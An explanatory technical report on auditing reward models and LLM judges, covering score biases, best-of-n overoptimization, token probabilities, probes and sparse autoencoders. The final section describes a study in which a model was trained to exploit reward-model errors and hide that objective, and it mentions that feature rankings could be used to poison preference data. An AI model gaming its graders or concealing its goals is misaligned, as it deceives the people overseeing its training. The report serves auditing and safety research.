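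The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that judges' disagreements with people were especially large for length and vagueness. Both studies included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference in results probably comes largely from the method. Ordinary long answers may differ from short ones in ways that hide an effect of length, while the paired edits test something narrower by padding an answer on purpose. The paired edits are more relevant for an auditor who wants to know whether padding makes a judge more likely to prefer an answer.

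Repeating the same query shows how much a judge's verdict depends on chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench and measured each judge's consistency with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, for which researchers usually want at least 0.8. Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51. Much of this inconsistency depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, the chosen temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats. An auditor should therefore test a judge at the temperature the developer used in training.

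However, a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on repeated runs more than 95% of the time, yet they had the two largest position biases. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a bias. If a judge marks 5 points too high on average, with random variation of 4 points, its typical error is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4. Averaging 16 runs reduces the error only to √(5² + 4²/16), or 5.1.

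### Selecting harder for score

Paired edits show what raises a score but not how much damage the grader does when a model is trained to raise that score. Best-of-n selection is an inexpensive way to measure that damage. The auditor generates n answers to a prompt, keeps the one that scores highest, and has people rate it. Increasing n selects more strongly for a high score.

Researchers measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the selected answers have the same distribution as ordinary ones and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n it is

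KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the model's ordinary answers are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), a random answer's rank is spread evenly over that range. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

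With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is an upper bound, not always the exact distance. For instance, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing among 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the distance is zero.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they selected harder for the smaller model's score, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

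- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

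*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence.

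They tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. For their smallest reward models, though, plain log M fitted about as well. Either way, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. Neither Gao's team nor Aouad's measured quality with human ratings, so an auditor shouldn't rely on these formulas to locate the peak for a real grader.

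An auditor can measure how choosing answers by score affects their quality as judged by people. For example, 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts need 100,000 scores, but people only have to rate the highest-scoring answer out of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each prompt, or 400 answers in all. If the scores keep rising as there are more answers to choose from while the human ratings fall, choosing by score exploits a fault in the grader.

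A version of the model from before it trained against the grader would suit this test better than the released model, because that training may already have pushed the released model's answers past the peak. Reinforcement learning can also move a model much further than best-of-n does, so a clean result applies only to fairly mild selection.

### Scoring every possible answer

An auditor can score every possible answer to a question if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and submitted every token (a word or word piece) in each model's vocabulary as the answer. That took about 128,000 scores for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma.

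The reward models differed a great deal. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the other put "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also ranked some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appeared mostly in rejected answers in the training data. The average score over the tokens that all ten models share ranged from −30.4 to 16.6 across the models, so raw scores can't be compared across reward models either.

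They also compared the reward models with about 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that ranks things, people and concepts. Out of about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked around 200th for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the reward models. Some difference is unsurprising, because the visitors weren't a representative sample, saw pictures and could ask for more context, but a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain that way.

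More common words also tended to score higher, although the pattern weakened for the positively worded questions once Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were.

This kind of search tests every one-token answer, but only for the chosen prompt. Testing every two-token answer would take more than 16 billion scores for a Llama-based model. The scores also don't show why a reward model prefers certain answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that Llama-based reward models lean towards words about agency and Gemma-based ones towards words about connection with others. It traced the difference to the underlying language models, but this required those models' word probabilities as well as the reward models' scores.

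### What these tests miss

By the 3/p rule, random queries are likely to miss rare faults. A developer may also cap the number of queries, since enough scores would let someone train a copy of the grader.

Paired edits only test features that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates the search for these features. It generates possible reasons for a reward model's preferences, then keeps those that hold up when the answers are changed to test them. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six suspicious patterns in one reward model, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Such a tool finds more features to test but can't show that it has found them all.

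Some features are also very hard to separate. Length and tone are fairly easy, but it is much harder to add specific detail to an answer without making it longer, or to remove all the flattery without changing its warmth. When features change together, paired edits measure their combined effect.

Correlated features also cause problems when a developer repairs a grader. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can't use scores on a fixed set of test answers to distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the auditor also knows the true quality of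 every answer. They reviewed 30 published repair methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

An auditor can test a repaired grader without access to its internals. The auditor uses the grader to select answers or train a model, then checks the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models.

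### Questions that scores settle

By the two-grader test, scores are enough for the questions below, provided they come from the grader the developer actually used.

| Question | Test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the grader pick the better answer in a given subject? | Agreement, corrected for chance | Trusted labels in that subject |
| How much does a particular feature change the score? | Paired edits | Careful rewrites, and a few hundred pairs for a small effect |
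| Do people share the grader's preference? | Human votes on the same pairs | Several voters per pair |
| Does the score change with the group mentioned? | Swapping the group's name | Prompts where the right answer stays the same |
| Does a judge's verdict depend on order or chance? | Swapped and repeated queries | The instructions and temperature used in training |
| Does selecting for score eventually make answers worse? | Best-of-n at several values of n | Human ratings, and ideally the model from before training against the grader |
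| Has a repair moved the fault to another feature? | Selection or training against the repaired grader | Measurements of the resulting answers |

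## What token probabilities add when the grader is a language model

Before a judge prints "4", it computes a probability for every word or word piece it could print at that point. An auditor who receives these probabilities can see how likely the judge was to print "3" or "5" instead.

### Two judges that both print "4"

Suppose two judges grade the same answer from 1 to 5, with these invented probabilities:

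| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.30 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 3.55 |

Both print "4" because it is the most probable score. The expected score multiplies each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

expected score = Σ s · p(s)

The expected score is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.30 for judge A and 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.55 for judge B. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two different sets of probabilities can give the same printed score but different expected scores.

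At temperature 1, the judges print each score in proportion to its probability, so an auditor could also find this difference by repeating the query. But the auditor would need about 250 printed verdicts to estimate judge B's expected score to within 0.1, while one set of probabilities gives it directly. At temperature 0, both judges print "4" every time, so repeating the query would not reveal the difference.

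An auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model on the judge's printed verdicts or on expected scores calculated from token probabilities, and report results for that kind of score first. Suppose hedging lowers a judge's expected score from 4.3 to 4.1 on every question, but the judge still prints "4" each time at temperature 0. If the developer trained on the printed verdicts, the judge's slight bias against hedging had no effect on training.

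### Expected scores and ties

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared expected scores with printed scores for four judges. The expected score agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored answers one at a time without reasoning first, using the expected score raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

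Most of the gain comes from pairs whose printed scores tie. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o printed the same score for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. In those pairs, the expected score was still higher for the better answer about 70% of the time. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's printed scores still tied in 20% of pairs.

These judges are now old, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found a similar gain with the larger Qwen3-235B. The model averaged 0.744 on RewardBench 2 with expected scores and 0.698 with the most probable score. On another benchmark, expected scores raised agreement with people from 60.4% to 62.7% but slightly lowered the rank correlation, from 0.70 to 0.67.

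Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can also break ties, without token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking which answer was better cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference labels rated one answer higher, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. However, a judge that compares answers is a different grader from one that scores them separately, so this test doesn't show what the original grader rewarded in training.

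### Query savings in fairness audits

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how many queries an auditor saves by seeing richer outputs. They audited small neural networks that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The auditor saw either the yes-or-no decisions, the scores (probabilities between 0 and 1), or the logits (the raw outputs that are converted into those probabilities).

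The audit tested whether the gap between men and women was above 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor compared how well the results so far fitted a gap above that limit and a gap within it:

Λ = ln(best likelihood with a gap above the limit / best likelihood with a gap within it)

The audit reported a violation once Λ reached 2.77, meaning the first explanation fitted about 16 times better than the second. It reported compliance once Λ fell to −1.56, meaning the second fitted nearly five times better. Otherwise it continued until it had used 4,000 queries or run out of people to test. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one model on each of two datasets.

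| Dataset and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, all people | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, all people | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| ACS, high earners only | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | Inconclusive |
| Adult, high earners only | 7.5 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

When the audit covered everyone, it needed fewer queries with richer outputs. This advantage disappeared for high earners in the Adult data, where the gap was close to the limit and there were fewer people to test. For high earners in the ACS data, scores helped, but the audit was inconclusive with logits.

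An auditor who has unrounded scores can compute the logit of a score S as ln(S / (1 − S)), so the scores and the logits contain the same information. The fall from 2,157 queries to 708 is therefore a part of the savings that must come from the change of scale and the limit chosen for it, rather than from better access.

The richer audits also tested a different quantity, the gap in average scores or logits. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 0.9 and every woman 0.6, and approves anyone above 0.5. It approves everyone, so there is no gap in its decisions, but the average scores differ by 0.3. For this reason, Pitsiorlas and colleagues call these proxy audits. An auditor who uses expected scores to look for bias in a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts has the same problem, and should check whether any gap also appears in the verdicts.

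### Near-ties and calibration

Token probabilities can also show an auditor which verdicts to check by hand. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems, then judge whether their own answers were correct. The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model and problems. The printed verdict alone leaves most answers tied, so it gives a reviewer little help in deciding which to check first.

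Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest probability of "yes" caught between 8% and 31% of the errors, while a random 5% would catch about 5%. The 8% came from a model that got nearly half its answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have caught only about 10% of its errors in a 5% review.

To use the probabilities as more than a ranking, the auditor needs to know whether the judge is calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) defines a calibrated judge as one whose expressed confidence matches its accuracy. For example, verdicts with probability 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. To check this, the auditor groups verdicts by probability and compares each group with trusted labels.

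Landesberg ran this check on 490 pairs of answers and found severe overconfidence. In the group where the judge's token probabilities favored answer A most strongly, those probabilities averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of cases. The average error across five groups was 0.27. It was only 0.12 when the judge had to state a probability in words, and an auditor can get stated probabilities without access to token probabilities.

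Stated confidence can also fail to separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested panels of three judges on claims with conflicting evidence, where the correct verdict was "conflicting". The panels' stated confidence averaged 0.90 when they wrongly chose a side on these claims and 0.93 when they correctly chose a side on other claims. No confidence cut-off could remove most of the errors without also removing many correct verdicts.

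An overconfident judge may still rank answers well. An auditor with enough labels can learn to read this judge's 0.98 as about 0.61. But as Landesberg points out, a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't change which answer wins. Calibration therefore matters most when someone uses the size of the probability, for instance to give uncertain verdicts less weight in training.

### When the judge reasons first

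Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The probabilities at the end then describe the verdict given that particular reasoning, and the judge might have reasoned differently. If z stands for the reasoning text, the overall probability of score s is

p(s) = Σ p(z) · p(s | z)

where the sum covers every text the judge could have written. The auditor sees only p(s | z) for one text. By that point the reasoning may already say "this deserves a 4", so the last step merely copies the conclusion.

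Xu tried to use verdict probabilities to check whether a judge had nearly chosen "conflicting". The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had to give its reasoning before its verdict. In 279 responses, the probability of the printed verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge wrongly chose a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. These figures don't show whether the judge's reasoning came close to a different verdict, though an auditor could easily mistake them for evidence that the judge was certain.

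Wang and colleagues found a weaker version of the same narrowing. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons where the judge gave numerical scores. But removing the reasoning step changes the grader, so results obtained without it may not apply to the judge the developer used.

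It is safer to run the whole judge several times at the developer's temperature and count the verdicts. If 13 of 20 runs end in "4" and 7 end in "3", the estimated expected score is 3.65, even if each run gave its own verdict a probability near 1. This method requires only the scores. Asking a different question can also help. Xu asked another judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, and it identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen a side. The judge could therefore identify the conflict in those cases, but it may not have done so when it gave its original verdicts.

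### Signs that the judge has changed

The company that runs a rented judge can update the model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed an inexpensive check for such changes. It sends the single letter "x" several times, requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the most probable tokens' probabilities. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes other users' requests alongside. The check therefore averages each token's values before and after a suspected change, and takes the average size of the differences:

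S = average over tokens of |average before − average after|

To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the two sets of replies together many times and recalculates S.

In tests on five open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Its average AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two methods that use only the model's text. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while the other two methods would cost $332 and $146. Changes made with LoRA, a common form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, were much harder to detect.

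Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (specific models at specific providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a provider could recognize the test queries and return old values.

An auditor also needs token probabilities that the developer saved during training. Without them, the auditor can detect changes to the judge from now on but can't tell whether today's judge is the one that graded the training answers. An earlier swap is a case of false evidence, and Goyal, Cen and Ho found that raw scores helped a detector only modestly with such cases.

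Token probabilities are also often unavailable. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities, and these covered only the top 5 to 20 tokens. *RubricRefine* (2026) had to leave OpenAI's o3-mini out of its tests of expected scores because it didn't provide token probabilities. Developers have some reason to be cautious about sharing them, since they can reveal details of a model's design.

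### Reward models, verifiers and base models

Access to token probabilities adds little for a standard reward model, because its score is already the network's raw final output. The auditor can check calibration from scores alone by comparing the preferences that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts with people's choices. If the developer rounds or clips the scores before using them in training, the auditor should also ask for the original values. A verifier has no token probabilities.

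The language model that a reward model is built from has token probabilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used these probabilities to investigate why Llama-based reward models favour agency and Gemma-based ones favour connection. It found the same difference in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave to 82 nouns, both before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

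It also compared the two language models across their shared vocabulary. If p and q are the probabilities they give to a word, log q − log p shows which model favors it. The trouble is that this difference can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write, so the study weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

In an invented example using natural logarithms, a word whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.40 gets a value of 0.63. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets only 0.000003, although its probability rose by a much larger factor. When the study compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of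 Llama and Gemma models.

The study trained reward models from both starting points on the same human choices, with the same settings, to see whether training removes the difference. With about 77,000 choices, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 choices or more were needed to largely remove it. In another test, reward models based on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 choices.

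An auditor who knows which public model a reward model was trained from can therefore look for likely biases without access to the reward model, then test for them using the reward model's scores. If the developer started from a private model, the auditor would also need that model's token probabilities.

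## What activations add: reading what the grader responds to

An auditor who receives a grader's activations can investigate three questions that scores leave open:

- Which features of an answer does the grader represent?
- Does it register an error that it then fails to penalize?
- Which features that nobody thought of testing separate the answers it prefers from the ones it rejects?

The two main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe tests for a property the auditor has already named, such as a wrong date, while a sparse autoencoder can also reveal properties nobody has named.

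### How a probe works

Take the reward model that gives the same score to "It opened in 1859" and "It opened in 1869". To find out whether its inner layers distinguish right dates from wrong ones, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Write several hundred answers with right and wrong dates, and label each one.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the activations of one layer, usually at the last token, when the network has processed the whole answer.
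3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the reward model unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on questions that were not in its training data.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which gives each activation h a weight w:

P(right) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

A real layer has thousands of activations, but a made-up layer with two is enough to show how a reward model can represent an error without lowering the score. In this example, the value head's weights are 1 and 0, the probe's are 0 and 3, and b is 0.

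| Answer | Activations | Score | Probe's P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 2, 1 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Wrong date | 2, −1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Only the second activation depends on the date, and the value head multiplies it by zero.

The labels used to train a probe determine what it measures. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether a judge's verdict on the program is correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the judge's activations contain information about bugs needs the probe for program correctness.

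Some probes predict things that an auditor could learn from scores alone. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes on four judges predicted which verdicts would change if the two answers swapped places, but an auditor can find this out by swapping the answers and running the judge again.

### When the activations hold more than the score

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They recorded each model's activations at a layer near the output, just before it gave its score. They then trained probes to predict expert ratings from the activations, using 1,280 of the summaries, and tested the probes on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and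 a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, although the gains for relevance could be due to chance. However, the probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings and the judges did not. When Haldar and colleagues fitted a similar model to the judges' output, agreement with the experts improved but remained lower than the probes'.

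The fluency result may partly reflect the judges' instructions to look for formatting problems, since every summary in the benchmark is in lower case. If the judges marked the summaries down for this and the experts didn't, the probes may simply have learned a different standard from the one in the instructions.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared the verdicts of 50 open judges with probes of their activations. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is the worse one, the verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time and the probes 84.6%. Much of the probes' accuracy came from length, since a classifier that used only length reached 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained information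 about quality that the verdicts did not reflect, but less than the 84.6% figure suggests.

The gain almost disappeared on benchmarks where length didn't predict the human label. On JudgeBench, the probes scored 54.8% and the verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, scored 54.5%. An auditor can therefore check how well length predicts the labels before asking for activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that probes are worthwhile when length alone gets about 75% of the labels right, though this rule comes from only eight benchmarks.

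They also found no gain on two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric. Haldar and colleagues did find gains with single answers, so the single-answer format can't fully explain this result. The two rubric tasks had only 80 human scores each, which is little data for training a probe.

There is less evidence on reward models. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that a middle layer's rank correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score's. This suggests that some reward models lose useful information between that layer and the score.

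### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single activations are hard to interpret. A network represents more properties than a layer has activations, so each activation takes part in representing several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any one input. Training needs no labels:

1. Record the activations x as the network processes a large amount of text.
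2. Compute a strength for every feature, then keep the K strongest and set the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
3. Use the remaining features to rebuild the activations: x̂ = W_dec z + b.
4. Adjust W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

Because only a few features are active on each input, training favors features that capture recurring patterns. To interpret a feature, the auditor collects the passages where it is most active and looks for what they have in common. There may be tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model do this and write a short label for each.

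*SparseRM* (2025) looked at the ten features of a Gemma 2 model that best separated true from false answers. Four had labels directly about correctness, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another was labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which could reflect how the true answers in that dataset happened to be written.

### SARM: a score built from features

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to build a reward model called SARM. Its score is a weighted sum of features:

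score = Σ wᵢzᵢ

An auditor can therefore break the difference between two scores down exactly into contributions from individual features. The table does this for the two answers about the Suez Canal, the confident wrong one, which scored 2.0, and the hedged correct one, which scored 0.5. The features and their values are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Activation, confident wrong answer | Activation, hedged correct answer | Contribution to the difference |
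|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Expression of doubt | −0.25 | 0 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Correct date | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.5 |

This reward model registers the correct date and rewards it, but tone outweighs it.

To build SARM, Zhang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 50 million text sequences, or about a billion tokens. They then discarded the layers above it and attached a value head directly to the autoencoder's features. They trained the remaining layers and the value head on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder's encoder fixed. In the smaller version, up to 144 features contribute to each score.

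The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a conventional reward model with more parameters scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size cut its score to 68.4. Computing rewards from features therefore need not make a reward model less accurate, although the best conventional model that Malik and colleagues tested scored about 10 points higher than SARM.

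Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features. A feature it labeled "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and one it labeled "Calculations and programming" has a positive weight. When they changed the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose and other scores stayed largely the same.

The feature labels are much less exact than the calculation of how much each feature added to a score, so an auditor could get the calculation right and still be wrong about what a feature represents. The examples for "Ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

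SARM also only helps if the developer builds its grader this way. Converting an existing reward model would mean retraining it, and the auditor would then be studying a different grader. *SteerRM* (2026) works with existing reward models instead. It creates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, then looks for features whose activations differ between them. Auditors use similar paired edits to compare scores.

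### SAFER: features that separate chosen from rejected answers

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) also left the reward model's structure unchanged. They trained ordinary reward models from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network.

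For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features. A score near 1 means that the feature is active almost only in chosen answers, and a score near −1 means almost only in rejected ones. C keeps rare features from reaching extreme scores by chance. With C = 100, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.02.

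GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. These included features for refusing illegal requests, protecting personal data and using disrespectful language.

They used these features to clean the preference data. They scored each pair by how much more the safe features outweighed the unsafe ones in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs, which were the most likely to have misleading labels, and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench.

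| Reward model | All the data | 4% removed at random | Lowest-scoring 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9% | 94.3% | 96.5% |

The gains are small. The smaller model's accuracy ranged from 91.2% to 93.0% when various amounts of data were removed at random, so a gain of 1.9 points isn't far above the noise. Removing more than 4% didn't help further. But the improvement appeared in both models, and accuracy on ordinary chat didn't fall.

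Shi and colleagues also showed that someone could use the same ranking to tamper with preference data and damage a reward model's judgement of safety. Developers therefore have reason to treat the rankings as sensitive.

GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but the feature's score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen answers. It may respond to refusals that name the harm they decline to help with. An auditor who relied on the label alone might conclude that this reward model favors harmful content.

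SAFER also ranks features by the choices recorded in the data, which may not match the reward model's scores. To find out what the grader responds to, an auditor could rank the features again, treating the answer the reward model scores higher in each pair as the chosen one. Features that rank high only in the second ranking would be good candidates for unsuspected biases. For this purpose, the auditor should use ordinary questions and leave out the safety filter.

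Training an autoencoder takes a lot of activations. Shi and colleagues used 100 million tokens for the first stage alone. At 2,048 activations per token and two bytes per activation, that would be about 400 gigabytes for one layer of a very small reward model. For a large reward model, it may be more practical to train the autoencoder on the developer's own servers.

### The hidden-objective game

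The best-known test of whether internals help an audit is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these errors, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

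Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | How the team found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Sparse autoencoder |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Questioning and sparse autoencoder |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Questioning and a search of the data |
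| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | Did not find it |

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and team 3 never used the weights, so the weights alone don't explain this result. Team 3 began the model's reply with words such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Some of the replies mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study about them. Searching the training data for those terms would have directly turned up the incriminating documents, but the team found them slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name.

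Team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One of those features led the team to the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text search with the same sentence, which didn't use the audited model, also returned one of the documents, in 20th place. Training data also helps people interpret features, since they do so by looking at the passages that activate a feature most.

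The autoencoder had some advantages over text search. For example, it could link a recipe with out-of-place chocolate to the documents about reward models, even though the texts have little in common. Marks and colleagues concluded that these tools can help in principle, but that the game didn't show how much they help in practice.

They also believe that team 4 could have won with queries alone, since team 3's questions required only queries. But without the data, team 4 had far more possible explanations to rule out. The teams also differed in size and experience, and only one worked without internals or data. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than of activations.

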